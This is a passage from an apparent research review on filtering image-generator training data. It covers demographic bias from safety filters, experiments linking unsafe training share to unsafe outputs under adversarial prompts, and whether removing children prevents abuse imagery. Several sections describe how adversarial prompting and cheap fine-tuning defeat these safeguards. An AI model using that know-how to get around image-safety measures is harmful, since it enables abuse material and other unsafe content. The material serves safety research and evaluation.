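After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples. In the weighted data, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values, and those of most other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to the originals. OpenAI aimed only to undo the bias that filtering had added, so the original preference for male chief executives remained.

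#### Removing near-duplicates

OpenAI also removed repeated images, because DALL·E 2's predecessors sometimes reproduced a training picture exactly. The company generated images for 50,000 prompts taken from the training data and found a few hundred true copies. Almost all were simple vector graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the dataset, such as pictures of the same clock showing different times.

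OpenAI looked for duplicate images by grouping similar images into clusters and searching only within each cluster, because checking every possible pair would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. On a small subset of the data, searching within one set of 1,024 clusters found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and combining the results from five different clusterings found 97%.

This step removed almost a quarter of the dataset, about five times as much as the safety filters, but human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller set. A repeat of the 50,000-prompt test found no copied images. The number of images a filter discards is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does, because removing redundant images can help a model, while a much smaller loss that falls mainly on one group can change what the model produces.

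### Which groups a standard filter excluded from DataComp

Bias can also come from filters that have nothing to do with safety. DataComp, a benchmark for methods of selecting training data, includes CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. DataComp's creators had already applied classifiers for unsafe images and text to the collection. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied the next step, the CLIP filter that keeps pairs whose caption matches the picture. They ran it on a smaller version of CommonPool, with 12.8 million pairs, and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as DataComp's creators had.

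Each group's pass rate is the percentage of its pairs that the filter kept. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" had much lower pass rates than captions with other identity words. The filter also favoured some stereotypes. Captions containing "queen" or "girl" were more likely to pass when they mentioned women than when they mentioned men, while captions containing "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass when they mentioned men.

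To study the images themselves, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 of them and examined about 11,000 that showed a single face. Faces labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. They call this effect, in which a group that is already less common in the data loses a larger share of its images, exclusion amplification. Images of older women passed the filter less often than images of men the same age, while images of boys passed less often than images of girls.

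The results for race fit this pattern less well. A method based on CLIP's own embeddings gave the lowest pass rate to faces it grouped as Asian, followed by White, Latino and Black faces. White faces, the largest group at about two thirds of the sample, did not have the highest pass rate.

The filter kept English captions more often than others. They made up 35.5% of the sample and had a pass rate of 48%, compared with 30% overall, so they would make up about 57% of the filtered data. This was predictable, because OpenAI had trained CLIP on English captions. Spanish, Dutch and French had the next highest pass rates, and pairs from non-Western websites generally passed less often than pairs from Western ones. The discarded pairs may include pictures of places and customs that are rare elsewhere in the data, in which case losing them may reduce the model's cultural coverage.

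These comparisons rely on software that guessed the gender and age of the people shown, and such guesses are less accurate for some groups. People also write alt-text more carefully for some websites than for others, so a group's lower pass rate does not prove that CLIP penalised images for showing that group. The study does not measure how a generator trained on the data would behave.

The same audit found that DataComp had lost harmless material about some groups while keeping sexually explicit text that an earlier safety filter was meant to remove. Among 400,000 pairs whose websites the researchers could categorise, 4,104 came from sites that an internet company's database listed as pornographic, violent or extremist. Of these, 211 had sexually explicit text. At that rate, the full collection would contain almost 7 million such pairs. The CLIP filter, which does not check for sexual content,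 let through 11 of the 211.

### How far developers can limit the losses

Developers can reduce this harm by choosing thresholds according to what happens to a flagged image, with a low threshold for removing it from training data and a much higher one for reporting it. Wrongly removing one image usually does little harm, whereas wrongly reporting it as child abuse wastes investigators' time. Amazon removed every detection from its training data, which was cautious and did little harm, but it caused problems by also reporting them all to NCMEC.

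A second check can also recover safe images. In the earlier example, suppose a slower and more accurate model reviews the 59 million flagged images, clears 90% of the safe ones and keeps the flag on 95% of the unsafe ones. The developer gets back about 44.6 million safe images, but 475,000 unsafe images also return, which nearly doubles the number of unsafe images in the collection. That might be acceptable for mild nudity, but it would not be for abuse imagery.

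The DALL·E 2 results are good evidence that reweighting can correct a moderate imbalance, and the method needs no labels for gender, race or religion. However, it can only add weight to images that remain. If a filter removes nearly every picture of a festival or a style of dress, the few left would need very large weights, which would in effect repeat them many times during training. OpenAI's work on duplicates suggests that the model might then memorise them. Reweighting also gives more weight to images that resemble the removed ones, which could include unsafe images the filter missed.

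Developers can check for such losses before they train. OpenAI's caption counts took only a few minutes on hundreds of millions of pairs and showed the gap between "woman" and "man". Such counts cover only words that someone thinks to check and that appear in the captions, so a group that website authors rarely name could disappear from the data unnoticed.

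## Training the same model on more or less unsafe data

In 2026, Friedrich and colleagues measured how much filtering reduces unsafe output, which OpenAI's comparison of two versions of GLIDE had left open. They trained the same image generator on datasets with different amounts of unsafe material, then gave each resulting model the same prompts.

### Seven training sets

The generator, PRX, has a denoising network of 1.2 billion weights and a frozen text encoder, T5-Gemma. Its training images came from three public collections of captioned pictures made by other generators, mainly FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images, or 1.2%, as unsafe. Its nine categories include nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm.

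The researchers deleted the flagged images to create a 0% set and duplicated them to create 5% and 9.6% sets. They also made three smaller sets. Each model then produced 10,000 images, one for each of the 1,000 ordinary and 9,000 adversarial prompts. The last three columns show the share of those images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, with repeats | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
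|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 0.6% | 23.8% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 1.5% | 29.0% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 1.4% | 26.0% | 23.5% |

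In the four large sets, more unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, but the increase levelled off. Going from 0% to 1.2% unsafe images raised the rate of unsafe output by 4 percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% raised it by less than one. LlavaGuard both filtered the training data and classified the outputs, which could exaggerate the benefit of filtering. However, the other three classifiers also showed a lower rate for the 0% model than for the 1.2% model (19.3% versus 22.9% with ShieldGemma, for example).

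Friedrich and colleagues summarised the pattern with a curve:

q = 16.6 + 10.6 · pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16

Here p is the unsafe share of the training data and q is the unsafe rate of the outputs, both in percent. The curve approaches a ceiling of about 27% and is halfway there when p is 1.2. If the curve is right, the unsafe images in the original collection already did half the damage that such images can do. But the seven training sets have only four different unsafe shares and the curve has four adjustable parameters, so its close fit is weak evidence for that exact shape.

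On ordinary prompts, every model had an unsafe rate of about 1%, which the researchers attribute to classifier error, so filtering made no measurable difference for people who were not trying to get unsafe images. On adversarial prompts, the rate was 28.2% for the 5% model and 18.3% for the 0% model, about a third lower. A developer who started with the original collection would gain less, because the rate would fall from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth.

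Training the same model twice can give different results by chance, so the researchers trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each and had every copy generate the 10,000 images five times. The rates averaged 17.7% for the 0% models and 21.8% for the 1.2% models. The highest of the 25 rates for the 0% models was 20.1%, below the lowest for the 1.2% models, 20.6%. (A few values appear twice in the published table, apparently through a copying error, but the ranges still don't overlap without them.) The 0% models varied much more, with rates as low as 11.4%, so a small difference between two single runs on filtered data could easily be chance.

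Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. FID was 28.1 for the 0% model and 27.9 for the 1.2% model, and CLIPScore was 0.261 and 0.260. But this filter discarded only 1.2% of the images, and a stricter filter can discard far more. Cutting the collection to a random million images did not worsen either score, which suggests that a model can lose many images without much loss of quality. A filter's mistakes are not random, however. DALL·E 2's filter, for example, removed a disproportionate share of the images of women.

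### Proportion or number

The smaller sets help show whether the share of unsafe images matters more than their number. Of the sets with 1.2% unsafe images, the one with 8 million images contained 96,000 unsafe ones, and the one with 1 million contained 12,000. The rates were 20.6% for the larger set and 21.5% for the smaller, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.145). If the number of unsafe images were decisive, the larger set should have produced a clearly less safe model.

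The researchers then put all 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million. The unsafe rate rose to 26.2%, compared with 20.6% when the same images were spread among nearly 8 million. They conclude that the proportion of unsafe images matters, so a filter that removes a given fraction of them should work equally well on collections of either size. The model trained on 100,000 images did not fit this pattern; its unsafe rate was 23.5%, perhaps because the training data had too little variety.

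One complication is that the proportion of unsafe images and the number of times the model saw one rose together. Every main run showed the model 25.6 million images, counting repeats. About 310,000 of these were unsafe at a 1.2% share and nearly 2.5 million at a 9.6% share, whatever the size of the training set.

To separate them, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model for twice as long on a dataset with 0.6% unsafe images. This doubled its exposure to unsafe images, but its unsafe rate stayed near 18.4%. Doubling the share of unsafe images to 1.2% without extra training gave a rate of 20.0%. Both rates were measured on a random 4,000 of the prompts. This supports their view, but it was a single run, and longer training also changes a model in other ways. They limit their claim to a fixed amount of training.

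The experiment also never used more than 96,000 different unsafe images, because the 5% and 9.6% sets repeated the same ones. A web collection of a billion images might contain 10 million different unsafe ones, and the experiment does not show whether proportion would still be decisive at that size.

### Which kinds of content respond to filtering

The effect differed between kinds of content. The last two columns show the percentage of all 10,000 outputs that LlavaGuard placed in each category.

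| Category | Share of flagged training images | Outputs, 0% model | Outputs, 9.6% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 5.07% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 7.11% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.88% |
| Weapons or substance abuse | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.60% |

Across the seven models, nudity and sexual content in the outputs tracked the unsafe share of the training data most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for each. Hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation. Weapons and substance abuse made up the largest group of flagged images but added less than a percentage point to the rate of unsafe outputs. A developer who can check only some categories carefully would therefore gain more from checking for nudity and violence than for weapons.

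The researchers suggest that a model needs to see nudity or a wound to draw one, while hatefulness depends more on a picture's context. This explanation is plausible for hate, but the evidence on self-harm is thin. Only about 190 of the original training images were in that category, and the 0% model produced 23 such outputs. With so few examples, a real effect could be hard to detect.

### What remains after filtering

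More surprisingly, the residual unsafe rate was as high as 16.6%. Friedrich and colleagues trained more models to find out why.

| Filtered training images | Number | Text encoder | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
| Passed by LlavaGuard, random subset | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 15.3% |
| Passed by all four classifiers | 6.69 million | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
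| Passed by all four classifiers, subset | 769,000 | T5-Gemma | 13.8% |
| Real photographs passed by LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| Passed by LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | CLIP | 14.7% |
| Passed by LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

LlavaGuard might have missed many unsafe images, so the researchers kept only images that all four classifiers labelled safe, discarding another 14.7%. The unsafe rate fell by only 3 points, to 13.6%. That drop is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the 0% model, so the stricter filter may have helped even less than it seems. Of the images that LlavaGuard passed, only 1% were labelled unsafe by at least two of the other three classifiers.

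The computer-made training images were another possible cause. Training on photographs from MONET, the open collection described earlier, raised the rate to 23.1%, above every result for the 0% model. The researchers do not isolate the cause of the increase. Photographs may contain more bare skin and injury that a filter lets through, and a classifier may more easily recognise realistic output as unsafe.

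The text encoder affects the rate. SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to weaken its links to unsafe concepts, lowered it to 9.6%, below every result for the 0% model with T5-Gemma.

 Filtering still helped whichever encoder PRX used. With SafeCLIP, the rate was 13.0% on the original data and 9.6% on the filtered data.

### The case for composition

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the residual rate mainly to the text encoder, which had been trained on unfiltered web text. By November they had changed their minds, and they now point to the denoising network, particularly its ability to compose unsafe pictures from safe training images.

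The researchers tried to remove unsafe content from the encoder's output. They averaged the encodings of 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones, and treated the difference between the averages as the direction that represents unsafe content. Removing that direction during generation did not help, as the unsafe rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. This rules out one simple mechanism, but the encoder could still carry the information in a more complicated form, and SafeCLIP's much lower rate suggests that the encoder is responsible for some of the problem.

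The argument for composition depends on ruling out other explanations, and at least two remain. The first is classifier error on badly drawn pictures, since a classifier may mistake malformed bodies for injuries or nudity. A quarter of the way through training, a 0% model had an unsafe rate of 33.5%, about twice its final rate, although its training data contained no flagged images. The second is that a model could learn a lot about nudity from images that the filter only just allows, such as pictures of people in swimwear and underwear.

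Two findings would count against composition. Human reviewers might find that most of the flagged outputs are harmless, or a model trained on data without one ingredient of an unsafe combination, such as blood, might produce the combination just as often.

Models can compose features that never appeared together in their training data, at least in simple cases. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on child safety, tested this with harmless features in celebrity portraits. They trained small models on blonde people without glasses and on people with glasses who were not blonde. The models could still generate blonde people with glasses, about 0.1% of the time with 750 pictures of people with glasses in the training data and 1.5% with 1,000.

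In a similar test with black hair, Kale and colleagues steered the model more actively towards the combination. The model produced it 9% of the time with only 64 pictures of glasses, and 27% with 250. A model's default output can therefore greatly understate what it is able to produce. This may not apply as strongly to violent scenes, because they take more than adding one object, while glasses fit on almost any face in much the same way.

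If models produce many of the remaining unsafe images by combining harmless concepts, classifiers may also miss some of those images. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) examines images whose elements are harmless separately but harmful together. One detector trained on such images caught 84.9% of the harmful ones when the pair of concepts had appeared in its training data, but only 69.9% when the pair was new.

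### Fine-tuning on safe images

Developers usually fine-tune a generator before release, often to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,100 high-quality images, all of which the four classifiers had labeled safe. Every model's unsafe rate rose, with the 0% model's going from 16.6% to 25.3%.

The filtered model remained the safest of the large-scale models, but its lead over the 9.6% model fell from 9.8 points to 6.9, and its lead over the 1.2% model, the more realistic comparison, fell from 4 points to 1.3. Fine-tuning had removed most of the benefit of filtering the original collection, although nobody had tried to undo it. Anyone with the weights could do the same, since each fine-tuning run took only about 34 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

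The rate still rose with SafeCLIP, but it stayed lower than with T5-Gemma. In a shorter test on 4,000 prompts, the filtered model's rate rose from 9.2% to 18.6% with SafeCLIP and from 15.8% to 24.5% with T5-Gemma. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the images more realistic and so made unsafe content easier to recognise. If so, the filtered model was already producing some unsafe content, but drew it too poorly for it to be recognised.

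### Newer released models

A similar explanation may apply to models that companies have released. Friedrich and colleagues tested models from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 to generators from 2026 and found that newer ones tended to produce more unsafe images. Nudity stayed fairly stable as a share of the total, while self-harm increased. The researchers suggest that developers filter pornography more carefully than other harmful material. The models differ in many ways besides their training data, so this comparison cannot establish why newer ones produced more unsafe images.

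Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, found a similar pattern with other prompts and another classifier. They gave eight open-weight models 6,432 risky prompts and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of two images showed the intended content. The success rate was 79.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3. PixArt-alpha produced explicit pornography for only 20.8% of the relevant prompts but bloody images for 91.2%, which fits the idea that developers concentrate on keeping out pornography. However, the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which probably raised those two models' success rates.

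Older models may also look safer because they misunderstand the prompt. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu et al., 2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five generators that have stronger language abilities. On 50 complicated unsafe prompts, 80.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, meaning they were garbled or only displayed text. When the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, 75.5% of the images were still damaged, so a safety measure was probably not the cause. The classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe.

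A model can therefore have a low unsafe rate because it lacks skill, and its rate can rise as it gets better at understanding prompts. Size alone does not seem to raise the rate. When Friedrich and colleagues tripled PRX to 3.6 billion weights, the filtered model's rate was 16.3%, almost the same as before. But the larger model used the same text encoder, so it may not have understood prompts much better.

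### How far the results apply

The controlled comparison used only computer-generated images. The researchers trained on filtered photographs but not on a matching unfiltered set, so they did not measure how much filtering helps with the kind of data most developers collect. They also tested only one model family, with short training runs. A main run took roughly 120 hours of chip time, compared with about 192,000 for Lens, although the chips differ.

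The overall rates depend heavily on the share of adversarial prompts, which was nine in ten in this test. If it were one in ten, the same results would give overall rates of about 2.9% for the 0% model and 3.1% for the 1.2% model. The adversarial rates are more useful to a developer worried about misuse, particularly since many of the prompts came from sites where people share generated images. None of the rates measures illegal content.

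The study also has ties to a developer, Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, employs the lead author and provided computing resources. Black Forest Labs (2026) says that its FLUX.2 models have less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities to serious risks as other leading open-weight image models. The study suggests that such a model could still score badly on a broader test because its developer may have concentrated on illegal content. This explanation suits the company, but it is also reasonable, and the study's finding that newer models are less safe is unfavorable to the industry. The researchers share their models, outputs and safety labels with other researchers on request, so outsiders can check the main figures.

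No other group appears to have repeated the full experiment. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) also compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, but its filter removes images of children rather than unsafe images.

The closest parallel in text complicates the case for filtering. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion weights on clean web text plus varying amounts of material from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The model trained without 4chan data scored 41.4 out of 100 for toxicity on one test, while the model trained on 10% 4chan data scored 49.5.

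Li and colleagues then steered the models away from toxic language by adjusting the models' internal activity as they generated text. With mild steering, the score fell to 36.3 for the clean model and to 16.3 for the one trained partly on 4chan. They argue that the second model had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

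This approach suits a closed model better than an open-weight one, because users of an open-weight model could leave the steering off and get the more toxic version. It may also not work for images. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their generators for appearance, not safety, so their results do not show whether a model that has seen more unsafe images would be easier to correct.

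## Filtering out children to prevent abuse images

A model can still produce new abuse images even if its developer removed every such image from the training data. US law defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. A large web collection usually contains many ordinary pictures of children and a lot of adult pornography, so a model can learn about children and sexually explicit conduct separately and then combine them. Searching the collection for known abuse images, like those in LAION-5B, does not prevent this.

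### What composition research supports

The small models that Kale and colleagues trained could draw blonde people with glasses even though no training picture showed the two together. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Okawa and others on how this ability develops, in which a model's skill at a combination depended on the product of its skills at the separate concepts. For example, a model that draws each of two concepts correctly 90% of the time would draw both correctly 81% of the time. At 30% for each concept, it would succeed 9% of the time.

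This gives developers a reason to filter, because weakening either concept enough should also weaken the combination. But the model may need very few examples. When Kale and colleagues tested black hair with glasses, 64 pictures of people with glasses were enough for a steered model to produce the combination 9% of the time. They therefore leave open whether removing even 99.9% of the relevant images would be enough. None of these experiments used sexual content. They make it plausible that a model could combine children with such content, but do not show how often it would.

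A developer could remove either adult sexual content or images of children from the training data. Sexual content is hard to define, and filters for it are unreliable. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images with high NSFW scores, yet the model still produced sexually explicit pictures in later tests. The residual unsafe rate that Friedrich and colleagues measured also suggests that such filters are unreliable. "A person under 18" is a narrower and clearer category than sexual content.

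Removing all images of people from the training data would cover both. Nichol and colleagues did this for one version of GLIDE and afterwards could not get it to draw people in any picture, harmful or harmless. This suggests that very thorough filtering can prevent misuse that relies on prompts alone. However, few customers would want an image generator that cannot draw people.

### What companies have promised

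Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the organisation All Tech Is Human, takes a less drastic approach, advising developers, among other measures, to keep images of children out of training sets that include adult sexual content. Stability AI made this a specific commitment in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, promising to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in its training data for image, video and audio models.

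On 23 April, Thorn (2024) named nine companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had committed to the wider set of principles. A fuller list from Thorn adds Amazon and Invoke, bringing the total to eleven. The commitments leave some discretion. For example, Meta (2024) says it will apply the principles "as appropriate".

Outsiders can check little of this. Kale and colleagues looked for public model cards for 14 widely used image and video generators and found nine. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora video models reported any evaluation for CSAM. The cards for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported no evaluation concerning children, explicit content or CSAM. The companies may have safeguards that the cards do not describe.

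### How well software can find children

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) were the first to assess whether filtering children out of training data prevents abuse images. They first compared more than 20 ways to detect children in image-caption pairs. Some methods searched captions for words such as "toddler", some estimated ages from faces, and others used a vision-language model to check whether a picture showed a child. The researchers counted anyone under 18 as a child, including in drawings and in pictures that show only part of a body.

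They tested the methods on hand-labelled samples from CC3M and LAION-Face. CC3M has varied web images with carefully cleaned captions. LAION-Face contains the LAION-400M images in which software detected a human face. The table shows the share of child images that the best method of each kind found, and the share of other images that the best combined method wrongly flagged.

| Collection | Captions only | Images only | Both | Other images wrongly flagged |
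|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 58.8% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | 67.5% | 86.1% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Using both the caption and the image found more children, but only about a third of the images that the best method flagged in the CC3M sample showed a child. The methods are also slow. Checking the two billion pairs of LAION-2B-en one after another would take about 10 years with the best method for CC3M and 476 years with the best one for LAION-Face. A developer could divide the work among many machines, but would have to pay for them.

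The researchers filtered both collections with the best CC3M method, because the best LAION-Face method required too much computation to run on millions of images. The filter removed about 27% of each collection, but it found only 87.3% of the images of children in LAION-Face. An estimated 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. The share of images showing children fell from about 7% to 0.6% in CC3M and from about 12% to 2% in LAION-Face.

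### Measuring how hard it is to get an image

The researchers could not lawfully or ethically test whether their models produced CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They filtered the concept "child", and glasses took the place of sexual content. They chose glasses partly because, like nudity, glasses can affect how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

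They measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, it fails with probability 1 − r, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The researchers reported the smallest number of attempts, n, that gives a user a 95% chance of at least one success. A user needs 9 attempts if the success rate per attempt, r, is 0.30, and 19 if r is 0.15. Halving r only about doubles the number of attempts needed, so a filter can greatly reduce r and still provide little protection.

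How small r must be depends on how long the developer wants to hold off a determined offender. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example of a long period. At five seconds to generate and check each picture, that allows about 126 million attempts, so r would have to be below about one in 42 million. No practical test could confirm a rate that low. Even if 900 test images contained no successes, r could still be as high as one in 300. An experiment of this size can therefore only show that a filter is too weak.

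The formula also treats attempts as independent. A user who finds a prompt that works can reuse it, so later images may take fewer attempts than the first.

### Results for the filtered models

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion-type models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of each collection. They kept the training method, the starting weights and the random noise the same within each pair. As is usual for such models, they trained only the denoising network and used an existing text encoder, whose training data still included children.

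People recruited online then rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses. A picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident. The raters also estimated ages, and the ages in the table are averages over the successful pictures.

| Model and prompts | Attempts, CC3M | Attempts, LAION-Face | Age, CC3M | Age, LAION-Face |
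|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, manual prompts | baseline | baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, manual prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automated prompt search | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | baseline + 1 | same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

With manual prompts, filtering clearly lowered raters' confidence, by 2.4 points for the CC3M model and 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model. But 12 attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23%, which is far too high for filtering to stop anyone. These attempts needed only the ability to send prompts, so the result also applies to closed models without other safeguards.

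After the researchers accounted for differences in image style and quality, the filtered models drew children at least six years older than the unfiltered models did. Many successes may therefore have been pictures of people close to 18 whom a rater judged slightly more likely to be a child than an adult. Getting a clearly younger child would probably have taken more attempts. However, sexual images of a 15-year-old are also illegal, so a shift in age is at best partial protection.

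### Fine-tuning and concepts missing from the data

Anyone with the model weights could undo most of the effect of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children, which took less than an hour on one chip. The number of attempts returned almost to the level of the unfiltered models, and the gap in age shrank to about three years. The confidence gap fell to 0.9 points for CC3M and 0.4 for LAION-Face.

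Filtering also made no detectable difference to personalisation, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to draw one particular person. The test covered only three children and used five raters from the research team's own circle, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that filtering may not prevent sexual images of real people, because the material a user adds can supply the likeness that the filter removed.

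A better detector might not solve the problem. To imitate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that appeared after the model's release and so could not have been in its training data. They could not get the model to draw the character from its name or from 20 descriptions. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 generated images showed the character wearing glasses.

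The character's name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have made the character easier for the model to learn. When the researchers scrambled the name and fine-tuned more of the model, the result was nearly the same, at 85 of 100. One researcher judged all these pictures. The model had also already learned what cats and cartoons look like, so a concept less like anything in the training data might be harder to add. Children are not such a concept, though, because a model trained without images of them would still have learned a lot about people.

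The researchers conclude from this evidence that child filtering gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. The claim about open-weight models is a little strong for users who do not fine-tune, because the filtered models required more attempts. It is fair for a determined offender, because fine-tuning would be a small obstacle.

### Effects on harmless pictures

A filter that removes images of children also removes much of what appears around children. The researchers tested this by generating 50 images with every model for each of the prompts "woman", "mother" and "playground".

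The LAION-Face model became worse at drawing playgrounds, but the CC3M model did not, probably because every picture in LAION-Face includes a face, and the faces in a playground usually belong to children. Most CC3M images contain no people, so pictures of empty playgrounds could remain after filtering.

Neither filtered model had more trouble drawing a woman, but the LAION-Face model more often drew women in a stylised way, for example as a painting. For "mother", both filtered models drew older women. Mothers also sometimes became easier to draw, perhaps because fewer of the remaining training pictures also included children. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings after filtering. They did not measure this, but it suggests filtering by age could also change which cultures a model represents.

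Some of the damage might have come from the many images the filter flagged by mistake. To check, the researchers trained two more models with filters that made fewer such mistakes but missed slightly more children. The more precise filters reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. On LAION-Face, women no longer looked more stylised and mothers no longer looked older. On CC3M, the new filter caused different problems, with fewer recognisable playgrounds and more stylised mothers.

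An overall quality score would not have shown most of this. The researchers compared the distributions of generated and real images on four datasets, and almost none of the differences between filtered and unfiltered models were statistically significant. Developers who want to know how a filter has harmed a model's abilities need to test the subjects most likely to appear alongside the removed one.

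### What a harmless stand-in can prove

The glasses test provides its strongest evidence about the filter. It shows that a model can still draw children after its developer has removed most images of them from the training data, and that fine-tuning restores much of the lost ability. Both findings hold whether or not glasses resemble sexual content.

The number of attempts is much less likely to carry over. Glasses are a small object on a face, and the test pictures showed mostly faces and clothed people. Abuse images involve bodies and poses, so that combination might be harder for a model to produce. But the experimental models were small, and a commercial generator might combine concepts more easily. Mai and colleagues add that a model may represent real abuse material differently from a stand-in, and that offenders may adapt models in ways researchers do not imitate. A safeguard that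 works on the stand-in could therefore fail on the real material.

It is also uncertain how well filtering would work on larger training collections. Creţu and colleagues expect it to work less well on billions of images, because the same detector would miss more pictures of children. They point out that fewer attempts were needed with LAION-Face than with the smaller CC3M. But children also made up a larger share of the images left in LAION-Face after filtering, about 2% compared with 0.6% in CC3M. Friedrich and colleagues' results suggest that the share may matter more than the number. If that is also true for children, filtering would not necessarily be less effective on a larger collection.

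An experiment could separate the effect of the number of child images from the effect of their share by varying the number while keeping the share fixed. It would still use a stand-in, so it would not show how often a model could produce illegal images.

### Auditing models without generating images

Researchers have begun to look for signs of harmful training inside a model instead of in its pictures. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Gaussian probing, which checks whether someone has fine-tuned a LoRA add-on to specialise an image generator in CSAM. This would let sites that host LoRAs screen them before publication.

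The method feeds random noise into the generator with the add-on attached and records the activity in some of its internal layers. It never uses a prompt or turns the result into a picture. The add-on's profile is the average

Φ = (1/m) · Σ H(νⱼ)

where νⱼ is one of m random inputs and H(νⱼ) is the internal activity it causes, averaged over the denoising steps. A simple classifier then compares this profile with those of add-ons whose purpose the researchers already know.

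Authorised organisations gave the researchers access to existing CSAM add-ons without showing them the underlying images. The method identified all 18 add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1. In a separate test on adult-content add-ons, it stayed accurate after the researchers altered the files to disguise them, while a method that used the raw weights became less accurate.

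These results are promising, but the samples are small. By the formula for repeated attempts, a method that misses 15% of CSAM add-ons would still have about a 5% chance of catching 18 out of 18. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not claim near-perfect detection in real use. False alarms are also a practical problem. For FLUX.1, the method flagged 4.2% of the harmless add-ons as CSAM, which would mean 4,200 mistakes in every 100,000 harmless uploads. It also flagged some add-ons for adult pornography, but a few of those may have been abuse models that nobody had identified.

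In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) extract a compact fingerprint of the largest change an add-on makes to the model's weights, without running the generator. The fingerprint revealed what an add-on had learned, even across different base models. However, they tested it with another stand-in for CSAM, the age of the people in the training pictures, so its accuracy on CSAM is still unknown.

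Both methods look for specialised add-ons. Neither shows whether a filtered base model could combine children with sexual content that it learned separately. An add-on that contains only one of the two concepts might also pass, even if a user could combine it with another add-on.

### Permission to test

Answering that question directly would require a legal way to test models for illegal output. Kale and colleagues describe how US law splits the necessary permissions among different groups. Reporting hotlines may hold CSAM and help others build detectors, but they may not generate it. Law enforcement may test what a model can produce, but might lack the money or technical skill. Developers generally may not hold CSAM or test whether a model can produce it, although they can use hashes of known images. US law has no exemption for approved safety testing.

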